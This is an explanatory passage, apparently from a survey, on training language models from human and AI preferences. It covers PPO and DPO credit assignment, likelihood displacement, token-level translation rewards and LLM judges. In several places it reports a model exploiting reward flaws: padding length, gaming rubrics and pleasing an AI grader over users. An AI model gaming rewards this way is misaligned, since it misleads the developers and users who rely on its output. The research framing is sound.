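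Separate criteria have had less success with crowdworkers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on different qualities, including accuracy. This improved the language models' evaluations but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'. In Hosking and colleagues' attention checks, a bad overall impression also affected the answers to separate questions, which may explain this result. Separate criteria can still help a developer who wants to give accuracy more weight than raters do, provided the raters can recognise an inaccurate answer.

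More time should help a rater who knows what to check, but a programmer won't find a bug by rerunning tests that all miss it. The experiments above don't establish how much the extra time helps, because none gave comparable raters different amounts of time for the same answers.

Helping raters check answers addresses that problem more directly. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 had to check facts and code, but its developers also changed how they selected comparisons, so the effect of the checking alone is unclear. Arena's fact-checking changes the ranking of models, but it does this by adding a second signal to votes people have already cast, so it doesn't show how they would have voted if they had seen which claims were false.

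Ratings collected after people use a response could capture consequences that nobody sees at first. Advice to quit a job may feel supportive when it's given but look terrible a month later. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The ranking uses behaviour such as whether users download the resulting files, try again or express disapproval. These signals come from different tasks than Arena's chat votes, so a difference between the two rankings wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind. Users may also download a report before reading it.

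## How a score for a whole response changes individual tokens

A rater who prefers one answer to another judges the whole text, but training can change what a language model writes only by making particular tokens more or less probable. Every preference-based training method therefore has to turn one judgment into adjustments to the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

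### One reward for many tokens

The standard reinforcement learning method for chatbots is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a refinement of the policy-gradient update. In the usual setup, which *SCAR* (2025) sets out, each token pays its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also gets the reward model's entire score. That token may be only the marker that ends the text, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to read an unfinished response and predict the reward still to come. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how changes in this prediction carry credit back to earlier tokens. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is

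Aₜ = rₜ + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

where rₜ is the reward at that token and V is the critic's prediction, which is 0 once the response is complete.

Suppose a chatbot writes "The drug did reduce strokes" when the drug did not. The critic expected a reward of 0.6, but the response scores 0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, the blame could fall in three ways (the numbers are invented):

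| Token | Critic that spots the error | Critic that misses it | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| drug | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| did | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| reduce | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| strokes | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A good critic lowers its prediction at "reduce", where the sentence goes wrong, so the penalty falls on that token. If a poor critic keeps its prediction high until the score arrives at the end, the penalty falls on "strokes" instead. In practice PPO also passes part of each change back to earlier tokens, which makes the difference less sharp. GRPO has no critic. It compares the response with others to the same prompt and gives every token in it the same advantage, as *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out.

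*DuraS2ST* (2026) describes a speech translation model that first plans the translation in text and then produces the speech. If the speech runs too long, a reward shared by all the tokens also penalises the plan, even when the plan was correct. The researchers therefore apply the duration reward only to the speech tokens, and the translation quality reward to both the plan and the speech.

Many of these mistakes cancel out. "The" and "drug" occur in both good and bad responses, so over many samples the increases and decreases in their probability largely balance, while the probability of "reduce" keeps falling. Giving every token the same reward therefore makes learning slower and noisier but doesn't change the objective. For the same reason, better credit assignment can't fix a bad reward. If a reward model overrates length, a method that identifies exactly which tokens add length will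 lead the model to exploit the error sooner.

VinePPO replaces the critic's estimate at a point in the response with the average reward from several completions that the model generates from there. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that this beat ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The method requires a lot of computation, since ten completions from every token of a 500-token answer would mean generating 5,000 extra endings.

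Methods that need fewer resources divide up the existing score. *SCAR* uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with what they add on average. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences first and then among tokens. According to *ASTERISM* (2026), other researchers have used the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each token. All of these methods estimate which tokens mattered to the reward model, without having a person identify which words were wrong.

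### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without a separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses. It starts from the log-ratio of a response y to a prompt x, which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

D(y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P₀(y | x) = Σ ( ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

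P₀ is the probability under the model before training, and the sum has one term per token. The loss for a pair is

L = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (D(chosen) − D(rejected)))) )

This is the reward model's loss from the Bradley–Terry formula, with β · D in place of the reward model's score. The constant β sets how much a given change in the log-ratio counts.

Each update pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, all with the same strength. Suppose people chose "The new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke" over the same sentence without "not". The pushes on "The new drug did" cancel because both responses begin with those words. Training then rightly makes "not" more probable and "reduce" less probable as the next word. But it also pushes down "the risk of stroke" in the rejected sentence, although the error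 isn't in those words.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, these outcomes are possible:

| | D(chosen) | D(rejected) | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −1 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Both fall | −2 | −5 | 3 | 0.55 |

In the last row, training makes the rejected response about 150 times less probable, but it also makes the chosen response 7 times less probable. The loss is as low as in the row above, where training worked as intended.

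The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, some other response must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They tested the simplest case by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the tokens that gained were variants such as "yes".

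A model scores each token by how well the token's vector matches the model's vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (−0.5, −1). One step along it changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the model has moved away from negation.

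Pairs of similar responses are therefore the riskiest. Razin and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented this, and worked better than adding a next-token loss on the preferred responses. Such pairs are common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) notes that developers often build preference data by having several models answer the same prompt. It also finds that preferred responses become less probable on both training and test data.

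These falls in probability can be very large. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons, and the log-ratio fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones. A fall of 11.90 makes a text about 150,000 times less probable. Meanwhile, the log probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also found that probability became concentrated on the single most probable sequence, while nearly everything else became less probable. This is worrying because GPT-2 got stuck in repetition loops when greedy search was used to look for its most probable text, but these measurements don't show that readers disliked what the trained models wrote.

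### How often models rank responses as people did

Models trained on preferences often still find the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model finds the preferred response more probable. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored between 40% and 42%, while the researchers calculated that perfect training would typically have reached 93% to 99%.

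They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. When its validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the gap widened in pairs it already ranked correctly.

DPO's loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on their final values. Suppose the rejected response started with a log probability 10 higher than the chosen one's. In the worked case above, the gap narrowed by 3, so the rejected response would still be about 1,100 times as probable. The chosen response would become more probable only once the loss had fallen from 0.69 to below 0.31.

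Users see only what the model writes, not these two responses, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's own responses. Both rose early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while GPT-4 preferred the model's responses less often, even though the loss on test data was still falling. This looks like the over-optimisation seen with reward models, except that the proxy here is the model's own ranking of a fixed set of texts.

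### Sums, averages and length

Length partly explains the low ranking accuracy. People usually prefer the longer response, but longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. When Chen and colleagues divided each log probability by the number of tokens (length normalisation), the four models' accuracy rose to 53% or 54%, still barely better than guessing.

Length also affects the loss. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training makes every token in both about 2% more probable. Each token adds 0.02 to its response's log-ratio, so the chosen response gains 8 and the rejected one gains 2. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44, although the model has learned nothing about why people preferred the chosen response.

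With length normalisation, both responses average 0.02 per token, so the difference is zero and the shortcut is gone. But averaging also dilutes local errors. If leaving out "not" changes one token's log-ratio by 4, the average shifts by 0.4 in a ten-token answer and by 0.01 in a 400-token one. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to generate text according to length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking based on them may be a poor guide to what the model will write. Normalisation also doesn't change the raters' choices, so if they keep picking longer answers, a model can still learn to delay the token that ends the text.

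### Rewards for marked errors

A single score doesn't identify which words the model should change. Two translations can both score 70, one because of several small slips and the other because of a serious mistake. Translation is a good place to try finer feedback because MQM raters already mark where errors occur. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) proposes training translation models directly on those marks. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used the learned metric XCOMET to mark errors automatically.

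Each token's reward depended on the severity of the error it belonged to. MQM-style penalties of 0, −1, −5 and −25 worked less well than a gentler scale of 8 for a correct token, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. On the gentler scale, every extra token adds some reward, even one inside a critical error, so the total reward again depends on length. Ramos and colleagues rely partly on PPO's limit on each update to keep long translations from benefiting too much.

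Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German examples from 0 to 100:

| Training | BLEU (× 100) | COMET-22 (× 100) | XCOMET (× 100) | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 43.07 | 87.18 | 94.97 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| One XCOMET score per sentence | 43.09 | 87.18 | 95.55 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| XCOMET rewards per token | 42.63 | 88.27 | 96.18 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
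| Human reference | – | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Token-level rewards scored clearly higher than a single score per sentence on both learned metrics, but the translators found no overall improvement. Metric interference is a likely reason, since XCOMET supplied the rewards and COMET-22 is closely related to it. On English to French, token-level training also lowered chrF from about 67.6 to 60.1, while BLEU rose slightly. No one rated those translations, so it isn't clear what went wrong.

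In a second test, with a stronger translation model and texts from the 2024 competition, human raters gave translations an average score of 82.6 when the model was trained with token-level rewards, 2.3 points higher than with sentence-level rewards. The advantage was greatest on long texts, where finer feedback ought to help most because a single score has to cover more tokens.

### Old corrections for a newer model

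*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) combined preferences between whole texts with control over individual tokens. Amazon had a large stock of human corrections to translations by its older systems. A newer model already translated better than most of the corrected texts, except in style, so raising the probability of the corrections could make it worse. The *StalePO* loss tends to lower the probability of both the old translation and its correction, but it lowers the old translation's probability more. A second term, called an anchor, adds a penalty if the model's own original translation becomes less probable. A third term compares all the next-token probabilities with the starting model's at every position, so that a large change at one token can't be cancelled out by an opposite change at another.

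These are the changes in the percentage of English-to-Hindi passages that passed each check, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The starting model's BLEU score against the human corrections was 37.4.

| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | BLEU (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 39.1 |
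| StalePO without the token-level term | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | 36.4 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 passages and confirmed the gain. The share passing all seven checks rose by 13.8 points, style by 15.9 and fluency by 37.3, while accuracy fell by 3.5, mostly because of small untranslated fragments. BLEU ranked the best method last because Amazon's style guide called for everyday loan words where the old corrections used formal Hindi. By the judge's scores, the token-level term roughly doubled the overall gain, but the translators didn't rate the version without it. Adding the term to plain DPO did almost nothing.

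### What token-level feedback misses

Rewarding each token can bring back older problems. *PAMT* (2026) rewards each step of a translation model's reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the reference translation. This gives more frequent feedback, but it again measures success by one person's wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues found a related weakness in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) when they used DPO's log-ratio to score responses. The log-ratio relied more on particular tokens than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, and it performed worse on paraphrased or translated responses. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, so the weakness concerns changes of wording more than changes of subject.

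Some faults also have no token to mark. If a translation leaves out "not", every remaining word may be correct. A summary can consist of accurate sentences in a confusing order. Even where raters can mark each error, adding up the marks loses part of their judgment, as the comparison of ESA with MQM in the first section showed. In the 2025 competition, programs were much worse than people at finding errors, so automatic rewards will often penalize the wrong words. Researchers are still testing whether these rewards are accurate enough. Machine Translate's guide to the 2026 conference lists a paper by Zi Chen Koo on whether XCOMET's error marks give useful credit when training a model to translate between Chinese and Malay.

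## Language models as judges of writing

Many studies in the earlier sections used a language model in place of human raters. The model usually needs no extra training, because a developer can describe the task in a prompt. One model can therefore rate translations, poems and research plans, but the developer has to check separately for each kind of text whether its ratings match human ratings.

### From a prompt to a reward

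A judge's prompt contains the request that the writer was answering, one or two texts to assess, a format for the verdict, and often a list of criteria. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges predict readers' choices between short stories, using several prompts written for the study. In one, the judge has to compare imagery, tension, structure, energy and insight. Another mentions only creative writing quality, and in a third the judge has to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. All the prompts call for a brief explanation followed by "A" or "B". The researchers tried them on 500 pairs of stories and kept the most accurate one for each family of models.

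A judge can also score each text separately. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes 28.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score can replace the reward model's. If the judge chooses between responses instead, a developer can use its choices for direct preference optimisation or to train a reward model. In each case, training pushes the writing towards whatever the judge rates highly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this has affected OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would like, which may not be what the user wanted. This impression comes from using the model and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained it.

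Developers can also break quality into a rubric, a list of items that the judge checks one at a time. A simple version of the reward is

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the text satisfies item i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Here is an invented rubric for a letter complaining about a late delivery:

| Item | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the order number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
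| Explains what went wrong | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for a specific remedy | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays polite | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Is under 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The developer can see why Letter A lost points, which a single overall score wouldn't show. But the developer had to decide that a remedy matters more than politeness, and a letter earns no points for qualities that aren't on the list.

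### Order and authorship

A language model's choice between two texts can depend on which it reads first. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the results. If a judge gives a proposal a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%, so the proposal wins even though it lost in one of the two orders. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't make the model better at telling which text is better. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and the models most sensitive to order still tended to be the least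 accurate.

Judges also tend to favour writing by language models. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) gave a model two passages, one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and one that the model had written. The model chose its own and praised its clarity and emotional depth. This is only one example, but the researchers also tested models on thousands of pairs of texts, and accuracy was especially low when one text was by a person and the other by an AI. That could reflect a general bias towards AI prose. Showing that a judge favours its own style would also require comparing its verdicts on its own texts with its verdicts on other models' texts.

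### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of chatbots. A model judge compares a chatbot's answer to each instruction with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. Developers could raise that score by making answers longer, as they can with many reward models.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to the description in *RainbowPO* (2024), a program fits a logistic regression for each chatbot, predicting the judge's choices from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

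P(the judge picks the chatbot's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + d + φ·z)))

Here m is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, d is how much the instruction favours the chatbot, and z is the difference in length. The program estimates φ, the effect of length, from the judge's verdicts. It then sets z to 0, recalculates the probability for each instruction and averages the results.

With invented values for two instructions, the correction works like this:

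| Instruction | m | d | φ·z | Predicted win rate | With length set equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a toast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 79% | 67% |
| Explain a tax form | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 65% | 43% |
| Average | | | | 72% | 55% |

Correcting for answer length raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's voters also like long answers, and Arena had not yet published style-adjusted rankings, so AlpacaEval's judge had presumably been rewarding length even more than the voters were.

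Developers can still influence the corrected score through length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey length limits. The model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the limit, and at the best setting it matched Mistral Medium, a commercial model. This is possibly because changing an answer's length also changes its content, so a term for length can't capture the whole effect. The paper argues that the right length is unclear for many requests, and that a fairer test would state the length in the instruction.

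### Open-ended writing

The 0.98 correlation is for whole chatbots, with verdicts averaged over many answers. In WMT's 2025 evaluation task, model judges were also much better at ranking translation systems than at ranking single translations. In a companion competition, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 30 languages on five kinds of problem, including open-ended writing, summarising across languages and judging other models' output. They also collected human ratings, which exposed limits in the automatic evaluation. Results varied substantially by task and language, so a judge that works for English summaries needs a separate check before it is used on, for example, Czech essays.

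Stories are hard to score automatically because two good ones may share few words and neither has to be factually correct. *LitBench* took its stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to the same writing prompt and readers vote. Raw vote counts measure quality poorly because early stories get more readers, so *LitBench* paired stories only if the one with more votes was posted later, and required a vote gap of at least 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so pairs were discarded until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

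The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Small reward models trained on 395,000 or more loosely filtered pairs stopped improving at 65% to 70% accuracy on the test. The version without length balancing strongly preferred longer stories.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used trained raters instead of votes. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, including stories, poems, scripts and speeches. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Raters scored the rest from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least 1 point.

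The two studies tested general models with a prompt, ordinary reward models and generative reward models. Developers train a generative reward model on preferences too, but it writes its verdict as text, sometimes after some reasoning. The table gives the share of pairs each type got right, with averages across models in brackets:

| Type of judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
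|---|---|---|---|
| General model with a prompt | 58–73% | 46–69% (55%) | 42–63% (52%) |
| Ordinary reward model | 78% (best) | 47–63% (52%) | 51–56% (53%) |
| Generative reward model | 78% (best) | 57–82% (67%) | 50–73% (62%) |

Training data probably explains much of the difference between the tests. *LitBench*'s reward models were trained on votes from the same forum. Those in *Beyond Correctness* were trained on other preference data, and one was built for mathematics, where the qualities of a good answer are a poor guide to which of two poems a reader will like.

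*Beyond Correctness* instead concludes that judging creative writing may require reasoning before the verdict, but its evidence is thin. One generative model had the highest score, 81.8% in English, while another reached only 56.8%. Among prompted judges, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1% in English, and reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. *LitBench* offers a cleaner comparison because its generative models learned from the same story pairs with and without written reasoning. Adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. That reasoning came from GPT-4.1, though, so a model that learned to reason about stories differently might do better.

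The claim that ordinary reward models perform no better than chance on creative writing also holds only on average. One of the four models got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, far more than guessing would explain. Two others have the same English score in seven of the eight genres. Different models are so unlikely to match this closely that one row of results may be a copying error.

Two features of the test are reasons for more caution. *Beyond Correctness* describes its pairs as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation three times that of the rejected ones. That couldn't happen if the two texts in each pair were nearly equal in length. The paper also stresses that individual models' accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% depending on the genre. Both figures are for Chinese poetry and correspond to 2 and 9 right out of 11, so a handful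 of poems may account for them. The evidence of a weakness on English scripts is more convincing, since 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on them.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are much better at rating translations, so they may also rate stories better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs in a broader test of judges.

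Predicting votes on existing stories is also easier than picking better new ones. For *LitBench*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best ordinary reward model selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. In comparisons by 46 crowdworkers, the higher-scoring story won 57% of the time and the other 41%. That is a modest result for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The reward model was trained on stories by people, and AI stories may differ from one another in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate prompted judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance at predicting the crowdworkers' choices.

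### Learning from professional edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues took their training data from a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and other faults. The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. An edit gives more precise information than a choice between two bad drafts, because the two versions differ only where the writer saw a problem.

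The researchers trained several reward models on 1,000 of these pairs, some to pick the edited version, some to predict the scores, and some to do both. The models trained to pick the edited version received each pair in both orders, so position couldn't predict the answer.

The researchers combined five collections into a test set of 4,729 comparisons, most of them judged by experts. The best reward model got 74% right. Prompted general models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better than chance.

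Some of that 74% could come from recognising unedited AI prose, because 1,120 of the comparisons set a human text against an AI one. This is less of a concern in a second test, which compared only revisions of AI text. The researchers had a language model repeatedly mark weak passages in an AI draft, rewrite them and merge the changes. The reward model then ranked the revisions, and nine experienced writers judged them independently. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than 1 point. So a small amount of expert work taught the reward model something about quality within AI writing, though it still disagreed with the writers on a third of comparisons.

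### Research proposals

Judging a research proposal means predicting whether the work will be worth doing. For *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four rating each proposal. The raters then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, a rater's preference matched that of people outside the pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion the figure was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Baig and colleagues report that agreement reached 68% when they combined discussion with keeping only the preferences that raters felt strongly confident about. Agreement among strongly confident preferences was 59% before discussion. The 59% and 68% figures each come from fewer than 80 comparisons.

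The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident rater scored the proposals at least 2 points apart, and that rater's preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it in 60%.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60%. Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its accuracy rose as it reasoned more, from 48% to 60% when comparing proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both settings.

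Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't seem to be enough for a model to predict these preferences.

The preferences may be a weak standard. Raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model could therefore disagree with a rater and still be right about which project would succeed. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids that problem by scoring experiment designs on their results, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat its expert baseline. Designing an experiment is a different task from choosing between proposals, but the contrast suggests that models score low on *TASTE* partly because they don't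 share the particular raters' taste. Larger datasets would at least reduce the statistical uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions, with reviewers' scores for soundness.

### Rubrics and overall quality

The case for rubrics rests on the idea that a judge can answer narrow questions more reliably than broad ones. *TASTE* tested a mild version of this by showing five models the guidance that the human raters had used:

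| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |

The rubric raised all five scores, by an average of 7 points, although some of the gains were tiny. Examples of the raters' preferences had mixed effects. This may be because the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

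A rubric also works only if the judge follows it. Raters and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still gave this as the deciding factor. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so this was about three more correct answers.

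A text can meet every item on a checklist and still not be one that people like. On the scale raters used in *Beyond Correctness*, a text that is complete and well structured but predictable gets 2 out of 3, and the top score is kept for originality and style. All the texts had passed a check for errors and for following the request, yet raters found clear differences in quality between them. A checklist of objective requirements would have given many of these texts the same score.

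Adding an item such as "is original" to a rubric helps only if the judge can recognise originality. The prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench were told to consider creativity, style and emotional effect, and they averaged 55% accuracy in English and 52% in Chinese. A reward built on such answers would be mostly noise, plus the judge's own biases. By contrast, a program can check an item such as "is under 200 words". Rubrics therefore seem better suited to a letter of complaint, where a short list covers most of what the reader needs, than to a story.

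Adding up the item scores also introduces error, as it did with MQM-style error totals for translations. A fixed formula can't account for one fault making another worse, or for a brilliant ending that makes up for a slow start.

*TASTE*, *LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* all tested verdicts on existing texts. Training on a rubric would change the texts, and a model could learn to meet each item in the easiest way, for example by adding a stock twist to every story because the rubric rewards surprise. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same judge, one on rubric totals and one on overall verdicts, and have people who hadn't seen the rubric choose between their texts. If the rubric-trained copy's texts satisfied more items but people still preferred the other copy's, the rubric would be missing something readers care about.
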